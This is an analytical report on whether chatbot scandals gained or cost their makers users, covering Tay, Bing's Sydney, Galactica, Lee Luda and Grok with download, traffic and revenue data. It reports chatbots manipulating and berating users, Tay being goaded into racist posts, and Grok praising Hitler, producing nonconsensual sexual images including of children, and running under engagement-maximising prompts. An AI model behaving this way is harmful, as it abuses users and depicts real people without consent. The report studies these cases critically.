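| Working with the customer interactively | Bad fashion advice | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

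In three of the experiments, people judged the company about as harshly for the humanlike algorithm's mistake as for a person's. When the algorithm had assessed applicants' personalities, people judged the university more harshly than when its staff had assessed them.

A modern chatbot has all four features: it has a name, it learned from data, it answers questions of taste and opinion, and it holds conversations. Its maker should therefore expect little of the leniency that people show toward a plain algorithm. In Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan cites Microsoft's Tay as an example of the risk a company takes by giving a program a name and a personality.

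Critics of the phrase "going rogue" fear that it draws blame away from the company. In these experiments, giving the algorithm a human name had the opposite effect and made people think worse of the company. However, no participant read that an algorithm had escaped or disobeyed, so a story in which the software defies its maker could still make the maker look like a victim.

A company's response also affected how participants rated it. In a further experiment, Fiat Chrysler had supposedly built faulty cars because of an algorithm's mistake. Participants rated the company at 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more human supervision. If this holds for chatbots, a company would win more goodwill by announcing a new automatic filter than by hiring people to check the system, regardless of which works better.

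All these participants gave their views soon after reading a short description, often of an invented company. The experiments measure the evaluation effect but not the awareness effect, and they don't show how many people would stop using a product.

### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple model puts the two effects together:

net users = (newly aware × share who try × share who stay) − (existing users × share who leave)

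The first part is the awareness effect, measured in people who still use the product after a chosen period. The second part is the evaluation effect on existing users. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a little-known challenger with a market leader.

| | Challenger | Market leader |
|---|---|---|
| Newly aware | 50 million | 5 million |
| Share who try | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those who stay | 20% | 20% |
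| Users gained | 1 million | 0.1 million |
| Existing users | 5 million | 500 million |
| Share who leave | 4% | 1% |
| Users lost | 0.2 million | 5 million |
| Net change | +0.8 million | −4.9 million |

The challenger gains even though its users are four times as likely to leave. It has 5 million users and gained 1 million, so it comes out behind only if more than 20 percent leave. The market leader comes out behind if more than 0.02 percent leave, or one user in 5,000. To make up for its losses at the same rates, it would need 250 million people to hear of it for the first time, and a company with 500 million users may struggle to find that many.

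The challenger's gain depends heavily on retention. If 4 percent of the people who try the product stay, instead of 20 percent, the company gains 200,000 users and loses 200,000, for no net gain. If it looked only at its 5 million new downloads, it might still conclude that the scandal had helped.

A second scandal will probably also help the challenger less than the first, because fewer people are left who haven't heard of it. Suppose the challenger now has 5.8 million users and the new scandal reaches only 5 million people who didn't know of it. At the same rates, it gains 100,000 users and loses 232,000. A company could therefore conclude from its first scandal that outrage attracts users, and then lose users by causing another.

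The model leaves out people who know the product but don't use it. For a market leader, they may be the largest group. A scandal could remind some of them to try it, as the news may have reminded people of Jackson's albums, and put others off for good. The model also counts all users equally, although one business customer may pay more than thousands of people on a free plan. It omits fines, lawsuits, and harm to people who never used the product. Some of the "newly aware" would have heard of the product soon anyway, so they shouldn't count as a gain from the scandal.

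### Where book reviews are a poor guide to AI

A publisher makes money when a reader buys a book, even if the reader gives up after ten pages, but a chatbot company needs people to come back. Berger and colleagues measured sales for at most four weeks after a review, and those sales don't show whether anybody enjoyed the book. Their 45 percent figure is therefore at best a guide to how many more people would try a chatbot.

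Forgetting may also help an AI company less than it helps an author. A reader could see a review on Sunday and find the book in a shop weeks later, with no reminder of what the critic said. Someone who later searches for a chatbot by name may find the scandal again in the results. Berger and colleagues explain similarly why bad customer reviews on Amazon do hurt sales. Shoppers who see them have usually found the book already, so the reviews criticize it without making more people aware of it.

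The criticism also differs. Even a harsh reviewer in the Times says only that a book is bad, whereas a chatbot that produces sexual images of real people gives many users a moral reason to avoid it. The researchers expected really negative publicity to turn most people away. But the chatbot also attracts people who want such images, while a bad review seldom describes something readers were looking for.

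Finally, it is often unclear whether an AI product counts as known or unknown. Berger and colleagues measured fame by an author's earlier books, so they would have counted a new Grisham novel as well known before anyone had read it. By that standard, a Microsoft chatbot is well known on the day it comes out. But people who have used Windows for decades may not know that Microsoft makes a chatbot until they hear about a scandal involving it.

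## What did Tay and Sydney do for Microsoft?

Microsoft had nothing to sell through Tay, its first notorious chatbot, which lasted less than a day in 2016. The second, Sydney, was part of the Bing search engine, which gained visitors and app users in the spring of 2023. Bing is therefore the better test of whether misbehavior attracts customers, and enough dated figures exist to compare its growth with the course of the scandal.

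### Tay

Microsoft's research division and its Bing team put Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a young American and answered anyone who messaged it, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft had built it for research on "conversational training" and promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Some Twitter users immediately exploited this by ordering it to repeat racist phrases, and it soon made racist and sexist remarks in its own replies too. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

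Two days after Tay's launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee said the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Microsoft later released a chatbot called Zo instead.

Most people who read about Tay could not have become users, because Microsoft had already withdrawn it. In the net-users model, the share of new users who stayed was zero. Tay was free, so Microsoft had no sales to gain either. Some people may have learned from the episode that Microsoft was working on AI, but a chatbot that went wrong within hours was a poor advertisement for the company's engineering.

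### Sydney, from launch to phone app

Microsoft had some warning about its next notorious chatbot, a new chat mode in Bing with the internal code name "Sydney". On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude and argumentative. Willison (2023) drew attention to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noting that the chatbot's behavior there was the same as what later made headlines. The thread shows that the company could have known about the problem, but not that anyone responsible for the launch had read it.

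On 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a new Bing that combined web search with a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At first, only a limited group could use it, and only on desktop computers. Everyone else could join a waitlist, and Microsoft promised a mobile version "soon".

Screenshots of hostile conversations spread about five days later. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described the best-known conversation, in which a user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film. Bing answered that the film wasn't out yet because the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone was faulty, and told the user to admit being wrong and apologize.

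On 15 February, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that 71 percent of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. It admitted that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers hadn't intended. Microsoft also wrote that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it said it had not fully foreseen.

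The most famous conversation appeared the next day. Roose (2023), a New York Times columnist, wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that Bing had declared its love for him. *Bing Unbound* quotes Bing telling him, "You're married, but you love me." A week earlier Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite search engine, and he now took that back. He is only one user, but his change of mind shows the evaluation effect working against Microsoft.

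On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. In the post announcing the change, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft reported that about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also stopped discussing itself. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* reported that Bing also ended conversations that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney".

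Some users wanted the old Sydney back. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, many argued that its eccentricities made it interesting. About 1,700 people signed an online petition to preserve it, few compared with the more than one million who had tried the preview by 22 February, though users could miss Sydney without signing.

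Within five days of limiting Bing's chats, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a chat and 60 a day, and it acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that many users had asked for longer conversations. The limits reached 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends, and 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Microsoft attributed the increases to better quality, and it also began testing a setting that let users choose a more precise or a more creative tone. It was therefore restoring the long conversations that people had enjoyed while trying to prevent the hostility.

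On 22 February, six days after Roose's column, Microsoft brought the chatbot to phones. O'Brien (2023) noted in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I* that this was less than a week after the company's major fixes. Microsoft had promised a mobile version at the launch, before the first hostile chat spread, and new users still had to go through the waitlist (Associated Press, 2023), so the timing is weak evidence that the company was taking advantage of the publicity. The release shows that Microsoft didn't consider the scandal serious enough to delay its plans for long.

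### Growth before the scandal

Bing's most dramatic growth came before the bad press. Business Insider's *See Bing's breakout week in charts as Microsoft taps new ChatGPT technology* (2023) appeared on 11 February, two days before the *Avatar* screenshots spread. It already contained these figures:

| Measure | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the Bing app per day (Apptopia) | about 12,000 | 102,952 on 9 February, a record |
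| Daily active users of the app (Apptopia) | about 380,000 | 572,965 on 9 February |
| Rank among Apple's apps (Apptopia) | 142nd on 7 February | 4th on 9 February |
| Daily visits to the Bing website (Similarweb) | 27 to 29 million | 31.7 million on 8 February |
| People joining the waitlist (Microsoft) | none | more than 1 million in 48 hours |

Sydney's conduct can't have caused any of this, because the public had not yet heard of it. Later installs are harder to interpret. Ariel (2023), of the app-data firm Appfigures, estimated in *ChatGPT Pushes Bing's Downloads to All-Time High* that the app had more than 700,000 downloads from Apple's store between the launch and 17 February, nearly as many as in all of 2022. He put the peak on "last Wednesday", with more than 150,000 downloads.

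Ariel was writing on a Friday, so he could have meant either 8 or 15 February. The 8th is more likely, because he also described a decline after the peak, and a peak on the 15th would have left him only two days to see one. Installs would then have been falling already when the screenshots spread. If he meant the 15th, Sydney could have contributed to the record, although Roose's column still came too late to do so.

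Ariel attributed the surge to the waitlist, curiosity about ChatGPT, and heavy advertising. ChatGPT was so popular that people without a paid account often could not get in, and Bing offered a free way to try similar technology. Bing also benefited from comparison with Google, whose shares had just fallen after its chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in a promotion.

The waitlist probably inflated the installs too. According to BGR's *Bing App Downloads Surge As Users Rush To Try ChatGPT Integration*, people could move up the list by installing the Bing app. The app did not include the chatbot until 22 February. Many of the people behind the record may have installed it to move up the waitlist and had little reason to open it again before that date.

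### Growth after the scandal

Sydney could still have brought in users later, since many people heard about it. Willison (2023) reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that a collection of its strangest replies on his website had received more than a million visitors by 24 February. About as many people had tried the chatbot.

Traffic to Bing's website suggests that the effect wasn't large, however. Similarweb estimated that traffic on 8 February was already about 15 percent above the daily average for the previous six months. By 20 March, visits had risen 15.8 percent since the launch, according to Similarweb figures in Reuters' *OpenAI tech gives Microsoft's Bing a boost in search battle with Google* (2023). The baselines may differ, but traffic seems to have been about as far above normal after the scandal as before it. People who believe that Sydney helped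 could reply that interest in a new product normally fades and that the scandal kept traffic from falling, which these figures can't rule out.

Installs did fade. BGR reported that the data firm data.ai put them at ten times their old level just after the announcement, and Reuters reported a data.ai figure of eight times. Microsoft's own figure after three months was four times. Microsoft may have counted differently from data.ai, but one would expect a decline after a launch.

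On 8 March Microsoft announced in *The New Bing and Edge – Progress from First Month* that Bing had passed 100 million daily active users. It credited "a number of years of steady progress" and "a little bit of a boost" from more than a million new preview users. Journalists often connected the 100 million with the new chatbot, but those preview users would make up only about 1 percent of it. Microsoft gave no earlier total, so outsiders can't calculate how much Bing had grown since the launch.

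About a third of preview users, not of all Bing users, were new to Bing, according to Silicon Republic's *Bing crosses 100m daily users as AI gives it a new appeal* (2023). If there were one million preview users, about 330,000 were newcomers. The true number may be higher, because Microsoft wrote of a "million+" preview users in one paragraph and "millions" in the next, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT-fueled Bing now has 100 million users* noted. But more than a million people had joined the waitlist within two days of the launch, so they could account for all the preview users in the lower figure without anyone having joined because of Sydney.

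Microsoft attributed the growth in use to the rising popularity of its Edge browser and better search results from its new AI model. A company would hardly credit a scandal even if it had helped, so this is weak evidence against Sydney's influence. TechRadar guessed that many early users were "curious or mischievous" and would not stay. Daily counts of people joining the waitlist would be a much better test of both claims, because anyone the scandal attracted had to join it before using the chatbot, but Microsoft's published total covers only the 48 hours after the launch.

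People kept using the chatbot after it had become better behaved, according to Microsoft's later figures. Preview users had sent more than 45 million chats by 8 March, or about 1.5 million a day. Three months after the launch, Microsoft put the total at more than 500 million, which works out at about 7.5 million a day since early March ((500 million − 45 million) ÷ 60 days). Users had also created 200 million images. Microsoft was admitting more people and allowing longer chats over the same period, so the fivefold increase doesn't measure how much more each person liked the tamer chatbot, but it does mean that Bing could grow without insulting its users. In the same announcement, Microsoft ended the waitlist and again reported more than 100 million daily users.

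### Bing's share of search

The financial prize was in search advertising, a market worth more than $120 billion a year, according to Reuters. If revenue followed the number of searches, each percentage point taken from Google would have brought Microsoft about $1.2 billion a year. The web-traffic firm StatCounter estimates each search engine's share from the visits that it sends to other websites. The marketing agency MPG ONE averaged the monthly figures in *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026):

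| Period | Bing worldwide | Bing in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.20% | 6.91% |
| 2023 | 2.98% | 6.64% |
| 2024 | 3.75% | 7.38% |
| 2025 | 4.03% | 7.98% |
| January to September 2026 | 4.85% | 9.53% |

Bing's average market share was lower in 2023, the year of Sydney, than in 2022. It recovered somewhat during the year and ended at 3.4 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft's Bing*. Search Engine Land (2024) compared February 2023 with January 2024 and concluded that the search market was "essentially at status quo".

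Bing's share then rose steadily, from 3.37 to 3.97 percent over the year to December 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Search Engine Market Share Data Over The Year* (2025). In September 2026 it reached 5.29 percent, its highest month on record. Most of the rise came long after Microsoft had restrained Sydney, so later changes to Bing, Edge or Windows are a much more plausible explanation than a scandal in early 2023. StatCounter's data don't show which of those changes mattered.

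StatCounter's method may also understate the chatbot's success, because someone who gets a complete answer from Bing's chatbot and never clicks on a website adds nothing to Bing's measured share. According to the Irish Examiner, Bing's app had 3.1 million monthly users in the United States in the second quarter of 2023, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The new users were still too few to change Bing's position in search.

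### Galactica and Lee Luda

Two other chatbots of the period had to be withdrawn. On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on some 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and similar texts. Meta presented it as a tool for summarizing research and writing encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write convincing nonsense, including a history of bears in space, and to cite papers that didn't exist. Meta took the demo down after three days, though researchers could still download the model.

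Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references but quickly became a success. One likely reason is that the two companies had promised different things. Scientists had little use for a research tool that made up research, whereas many people who used ChatGPT to draft an email or amuse themselves could put up with its mistakes. ChatGPT was also easier to use because people could talk to it.

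In December 2020, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted about 750,000 users in under three weeks. Some of them tried to draw it into sexual conversations, and others posted hostile remarks it had made about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Customers of Scatter Lab's dating-advice apps then learned that the company had trained Lee Luda on private messages they had uploaded for analysis. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021.

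That April, South Korea's data protection authority fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000, or around 12 cents per Lee Luda user) for misusing personal data from private messages, not for the chatbot's insults. Losing the product for 21 months probably hurt the small startup more than the fine did. Even after a national scandal, Scatter Lab was able to relaunch Lee Luda in October 2022, with new training data and stronger safeguards.

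Like Bing, Lee Luda was already popular before its scandal. Its early users came for a friendly companion, and the scandal interrupted its growth. Neither case is evidence that misbehavior creates demand where there was none, though Lee Luda was suspended, so it is impossible to know how many new users the scandal would have brought.

Sydney survived partly because Microsoft could remove the misbehavior and keep the product. Most people used Bing to find information, and the hostile replies came mainly in long conversations that few of them needed. Galactica's errors affected what Meta had promised, and Tay existed only to chat with the public. Scatter Lab had built Lee Luda from the private messages, so shortening the conversations could not fix the problem.

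The victims differed too. Sydney mostly insulted people who had volunteered to test an unfinished chatbot, and some of them enjoyed it. Tay posted abuse about whole groups of people publicly on Twitter, and Lee Luda used the private messages of people who had never agreed to help build a chatbot. The people harmed by Tay and Lee Luda had much stronger reasons to demand a shutdown.

Microsoft also had more to lose by withdrawing Sydney than it had with Tay, or than Meta had with Galactica. It was competing with Google for part of a $120 billion market, and Google had not yet released its own chatbot to the public. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that because Bing's share was so small, winning over even 1 or 2 percent of users would matter to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had a reason to keep a misbehaving chatbot online while it worked on the problem,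 whether or not the misbehavior attracted anyone.

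## What did the Grok scandals do for xAI, and did the company invite them?

If bad publicity helps unknown products most, xAI should have gained more from a scandal than Microsoft did. Grok had only 1.9 percent of the American chatbot market in January 2025, according to Apptopia data in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), so it had few users to lose and many people still to reach.

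Three large scandals followed, in May 2025, July 2025 and the next winter. xAI had taken over X in March 2025, so one company owned the chatbot and the network where it misbehaved, and sold subscriptions that covered both. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026, and its stock-market filings now include user and revenue figures.

### Replies about South Africa

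On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is an organized campaign to kill the country's white farmers. Musk, who was born there, had promoted the claim.

The next day xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's replies around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

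This scandal gave people little reason to download the app. Grok's replies were already public on X, and they were more of a nuisance than something people would want to try themselves. Just before a new model launched in July, Grok had about 52,000 downloads a day from Apple's store, according to Appfigures data in MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. Without a count from early May, that figure can't show whether the scandal had any effect. But even if the scandal had caused all of those downloads, the new model soon added nearly three times as many per day.

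If xAI's explanation is true, the change broke the company's own rules, which counts against the idea that the company arranged the episode. The most likely motive for such a change is also political rather than commercial.

### Praise of Hitler and the launch of Grok 4

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X. The Washington Post's headline, *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), pointed to the chatbot's instructions. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the newspaper that the bigger question was whether users had goaded Grok or its instructions had been flawed all along. He thought this was hard to answer because Musk had vowed to build a chatbot that did not shy from outrage, so nobody could say what counted as normal.

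xAI's explanation included both causes. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. Three days later the company apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had revived old instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. When users posted extremist views, Grok joined in. xAI suspended Grok's written replies on X for a time and removed the instructions.

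By xAI's own account, an attempt to make Grok engaging led it to praise Hitler. This suggests that the company expected a provocative chatbot to attract people, but not that anyone wanted this incident, which came a day before xAI launched its most advanced model, Grok 4.

That launch, on 9 July, makes the scandal's effect almost impossible to isolate. Flirtatious "companion" characters followed on 14 July. Grok's daily revenue from Apple's store rose 325 percent within two days of the 9 July launch, to $419,000, before settling at around $310,000, according to MediaPost. Daily downloads reached 197,000 in the middle of the month. The venture capital firm a16z found that use of Grok on phones grew by nearly 40 percent in July.

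The launch of Grok 4 explains the revenue growth better than the scandal does. Anyone could read the Hitler replies on X for free, whereas Grok 4 was at first available only to subscribers. *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (Ariel, 2025) credits the new features and Musk's constant promotion of them, and does not mention the scandal. Ariel estimated that the app's monthly revenue, after store fees, rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. Revenue grew in every country where the app had earned money in June. Over the same period, revenue grew by 55 percent at Gemini and 40 percent at Claude, neither of which had a comparable scandal.

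The gain lasted at least through August. At $310,000 a day, revenue would total $9.3 million over 30 days, or about $6.5 million after a 30 percent store fee. That is close to Ariel's August estimate for Apple's and Google's stores combined. Either most of July's new subscribers stayed or others replaced them. The scandal did not stop people from paying for Grok, but nothing in these figures suggests that it persuaded anyone to subscribe.

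### The undressing of people in photographs

The scandal the following winter differed from the other two because the misbehavior was something many users wanted from Grok. According to Knobloch, in *Media report*, X called the sexual images of children "isolated cases" and said it had fixed the safeguard failure behind them. Musk said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results.

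Neither statement explains the scale of the wider abuse. The conservative estimate by Conger and colleagues equals more than two sexualized images of women every second. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued, put the total at about three million in 11 days, using a broader definition that also included men and children. Users had mostly asked Grok to alter a photograph, which requires no hacking.

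xAI restricted the service in stages. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users. A week later X said that Grok's account there would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing, and Conger and colleagues found that it then ignored most such requests. X also promised to block such images in Grok's own app wherever they were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them. In February Reuters found that the chatbot still produced them on request.

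### How large was the surge?

Everyone who measured Grok's downloads in January 2026 found a surge, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Kantrowitz's *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) reports that daily downloads roughly doubled within about two weeks, by Apptopia's count. Sensor Tower, another data firm, found that downloads rose 72 percent from the first 19 days of December to the same days of January. It counted 14 million downloads in December, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026). The table compares these figures with the others.

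| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in Apple's App Store (Molla) | 44th, 26 December | 4th, January |
| Downloads per day, Apptopia (Kantrowitz) | about 500,000, late December | close to 1 million, early January |
| Average downloads per day, Sensor Tower (Siddiqui and colleagues) | 1 to 19 December | 72% higher, 1 to 19 January |
| Downloads per month, Similarweb | just over 11 million, December | about 16 million, January |
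| Installs per month, AppMagic | more than 20 million, January | 8.3 million, April |
| Share of the American market, Apptopia (Reuters) | 14%, December | 17.8%, January |
| Share of daily American chatbot app users, Apptopia (Kantrowitz) | 12.0%, December | 15.2%, January |

Some of the disagreement arises because the firms compared different periods. Apptopia found a doubling by comparing late December with some of the busiest days of January. Sensor Tower's 72 percent is an average over almost three weeks, and Similarweb's figures, which imply a rise of about 45 percent, cover the whole month. A surge that faded during January would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the firms' methods. For example, one firm may count reinstalls while another does not.

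The two market shares come from the same firm but appear to cover different groups of apps. Reuters gives January 2026 shares of 52.9 percent for ChatGPT, 29.4 for Gemini and 17.8 for Grok. These add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, as do the shares for January 2025, so Reuters' figures seem to compare only the three biggest chatbots, leaving out Claude, Copilot and other rivals. Kantrowitz gives Grok's share of a wider group of apps. Grok's share grew by about 27 percent between December and January in both series, so the choice between them hardly affects the size of the surge.

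### What caused it?

Christmas explains little of the increase in downloads, because Apptopia compared January with the last week of December, when downloads should already have been high. The most popular apps as a group also did not grow nearly as fast as Grok in January.

The launch of the image button is a more serious rival explanation, although nobody needed the Grok app to use the button before the restrictions of 8 January, because it worked on X itself. Many of the people who installed the app in the first week of the year had probably just become more aware of Grok, whether from news reports about the abuse, Musk's promotion, or friends who were enjoying the feature. Download counts can't separate these sources, and only the news reports depended on the scandal.

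Grok had also been growing for a year. By Reuters' measure, its share rose by 12.1 percentage points in the 11 months to December, an average of 1.1 points a month, and then by 3.8 points in January. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, about 2.7 of January's points would need another explanation. Roughly three quarters of the 12-month growth came before January.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that he suspected promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X put Grok in its navigation bar and included it in some paid subscriptions. This promotion explains Grok's long rise better than its sudden jump in January, because X had already been promoting Grok for months.

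The charts in Singapore also show that Grok could become popular without this scandal. The Straits Times reported that Grok was among the ten most popular free apps on Google Play for most of January, but it had last reached the top ten in late November, a month before the scandal. On Apple's chart, it ranked around 100th to 130th in October and stayed in the top 25 from early January.

Apptopia found that 82 percent of Grok's weekly users over six months were men. This is weak evidence that sexual images attracted them, because most of those months came before the scandal, and Claude, which doesn't offer such images, had an audience that was 77.8 percent male.

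So the scandal probably brought Grok some new users in January, but the number is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from a small part to most of the 3.7 million downloads above Similarweb's earlier trend.

### Did the new users stay?

Interest in Grok lasted much longer than it had in August 2024. Dodds reports in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* that the app was still sixth on Apple's American chart on 2 February. By April, though, AppMagic's estimate of monthly installs was at least 58 percent below its January level. SpaceX warned investors in its *S-1/A* (2026), filed ahead of its stock-market listing, that Grok could have "periods of decreased Grok app downloads and user activity". It named rivals' new models and its own product cycle among the causes.

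However, many of the earlier arrivals may have stayed. Monthly users of Grok's features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million on 31 March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Even if everyone behind January's 3.7 million extra downloads stayed, they would account for only about 13 percent of that increase.

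Most of the other new users probably came through X. SpaceX's figure covers "Grok AI features", so it may include anyone who pressed the image button on X or asked Grok to check a post. X itself grew from 520 million monthly users in December to 550 million in March, according to Social Media Today. Some people surely tried the button because they heard about the scandal, but the monthly total doesn't separate them from people who asked Grok about the news.

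Making images with Grok remained popular. On 11 February an xAI executive told employees that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, and compared this with 1 billion for Google's tool. Grok's total averages 200 million images a day, while Grok had posted about half a million a day on X at the height of the scandal. One request can produce several images, so the total is a poor measure of the number of users. But it does show that people made nearly all of the images out of public view, and that restricting Grok's account on X did not end the demand.

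### From users to paying customers

Few of these users paid for Grok. In March, 1.9 million people, about 1.6 percent of its monthly users, subscribed to one of Grok's own plans. Another 4.4 million paid for X Premium or Premium+, which can include better access to Grok, but they may have subscribed for other reasons.

SpaceX reported that revenue from Grok and X subscriptions was $177 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. During 2025 the increase had averaged about $91 million a quarter ($365 million ÷ 4), so growth seems to have sped up. But the $177 million also reflects everything xAI gained from April to December 2025, including the subscribers who came for Grok 4.

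The restrictions of 8 January may have contributed directly to the increase, because people now had to pay to make images on X. Critics accused the company of making money from the abuse, but the sums were probably modest. X Premium costs $8 a month on the web in the United States. If a million people had subscribed just to make images and stayed for three months, they would have brought in $24 million, less than a seventh of the increase.

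Advertising revenue fell by $100 million, offsetting more than half of the gain from subscriptions. SpaceX attributed the fall to a rebuild of X's advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. That is plausible, but the images may also have kept some advertisers away. The company warned in its filing that Grok's more permissive features might cause "user or advertiser backlash", according to PC Gamer.

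The AI business as a whole, which included X, took in $818 million in that quarter, 12.5 percent more than a year earlier. Its operating loss grew from $936 million to almost $2.5 billion, mainly because of spending on chips and data centers. Even by a generous estimate, the scandal earned little compared with those losses.

The American survey reported by IBTimes UK found even less effect on payment. The share of respondents who paid for Grok had risen by only 0.001 percentage points in a year, to 0.174 percent, while more than 6 percent paid for ChatGPT. If the respondents were typical of America's roughly 270 million adults, about 470,000 people were paying for Grok, fewer than 3,000 more than a year earlier.

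Oddly, the share barely changed in a year when subscription revenue rose so much. Much of the growth may have come from other countries or from more expensive plans, and people who got Grok as part of X Premium may not have reported paying for it. The sample also had so few payers that the survey could have missed a moderate rise. But if a scandal had turned large numbers of curious Americans into customers, even a rough survey taken a few months later should have shown it.

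### Business customers and the autumn of 2026

Download charts are a poor guide to which companies make money from AI. In January, Grok had more daily users in the United States than Claude, according to Kantrowitz. Four months later Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Each monthly payment is about seven times the $177 million increase in quarterly revenue from Grok and X subscriptions.

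SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $431 million. Much of the growth came from renting data centers to Anthropic and Google, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026). At the full rate, Anthropic's contract alone is worth $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of the division's revenue, so demand for rivals' AI helped make the division profitable.

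Grok has one newer success, Grok Bot, an agent SpaceX released in August 2026 that can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices. By early October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers and used it for sales, marketing, engineering and IT. That group may still be small, but some companies were evidently willing to buy from the maker of Grok less than a year after the scandal.

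The events of January are very unlikely to explain Grok Bot's growth, since Grok Bot is a different product, released seven months later for different work. More use doesn't guarantee a profit either. Musk wrote on X that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", because agents need a lot of computing power for each task.

### What did xAI expect?

The best evidence about the company's motives comes from a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui and colleagues, published in February 2026. Their account begins in the spring of 2025, when Musk was about to leave his post in the US government. He then spent much of his time at xAI, trying to make Grok more popular.

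Two people told the reporters that Musk repeatedly brought up in meetings "user active seconds," a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. A company trying to increase that time has a reason to offer whatever keeps people talking, whether or not it is good for them.

xAI was also changing its rules on sexual material. It had once told several teams to skip such material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, according to two people, this had changed, and one worker on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was acceptable. The company asked employees who trained Grok to sign a waiver saying that they might have to work with sexual or disturbing content. It also had recruiters ask applicants whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

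The instructions for the companion characters are the most direct evidence. The reporters found them in the source code of Grok's website. xAI had told one character to be extremely jealous and to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from the user. It had also told characters to leave people "wanting more" and to restart flagging conversations. Someone at xAI plainly expected emotional and sexual attention to keep people using the product.

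However, the companions are fictional characters that talk to adults who chose them. Expecting people to like them is different from expecting to gain from sexual images of strangers who never agreed to appear in them.

### What did xAI know?

The warnings inside the company are more direct evidence about the photographs. X's safety teams repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that this might be illegal. From the spring of 2025 onward, the worker on the image generator often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90 percent of them. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views.

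xAI nevertheless had only two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, compared with dozens at some rivals. Three senior employees responsible for safety and the model's behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. Later that month X gave everyone with an account the image button.

These facts show that xAI had good reason to foresee the abuse. They don't show that it expected to profit from the abuse, because managers can ignore a warning out of haste or disbelief. Combined with the push for more use, they suggest that xAI knowingly accepted a serious risk for the sake of growth, which is worse than an accident but falls short of arranging a scandal.

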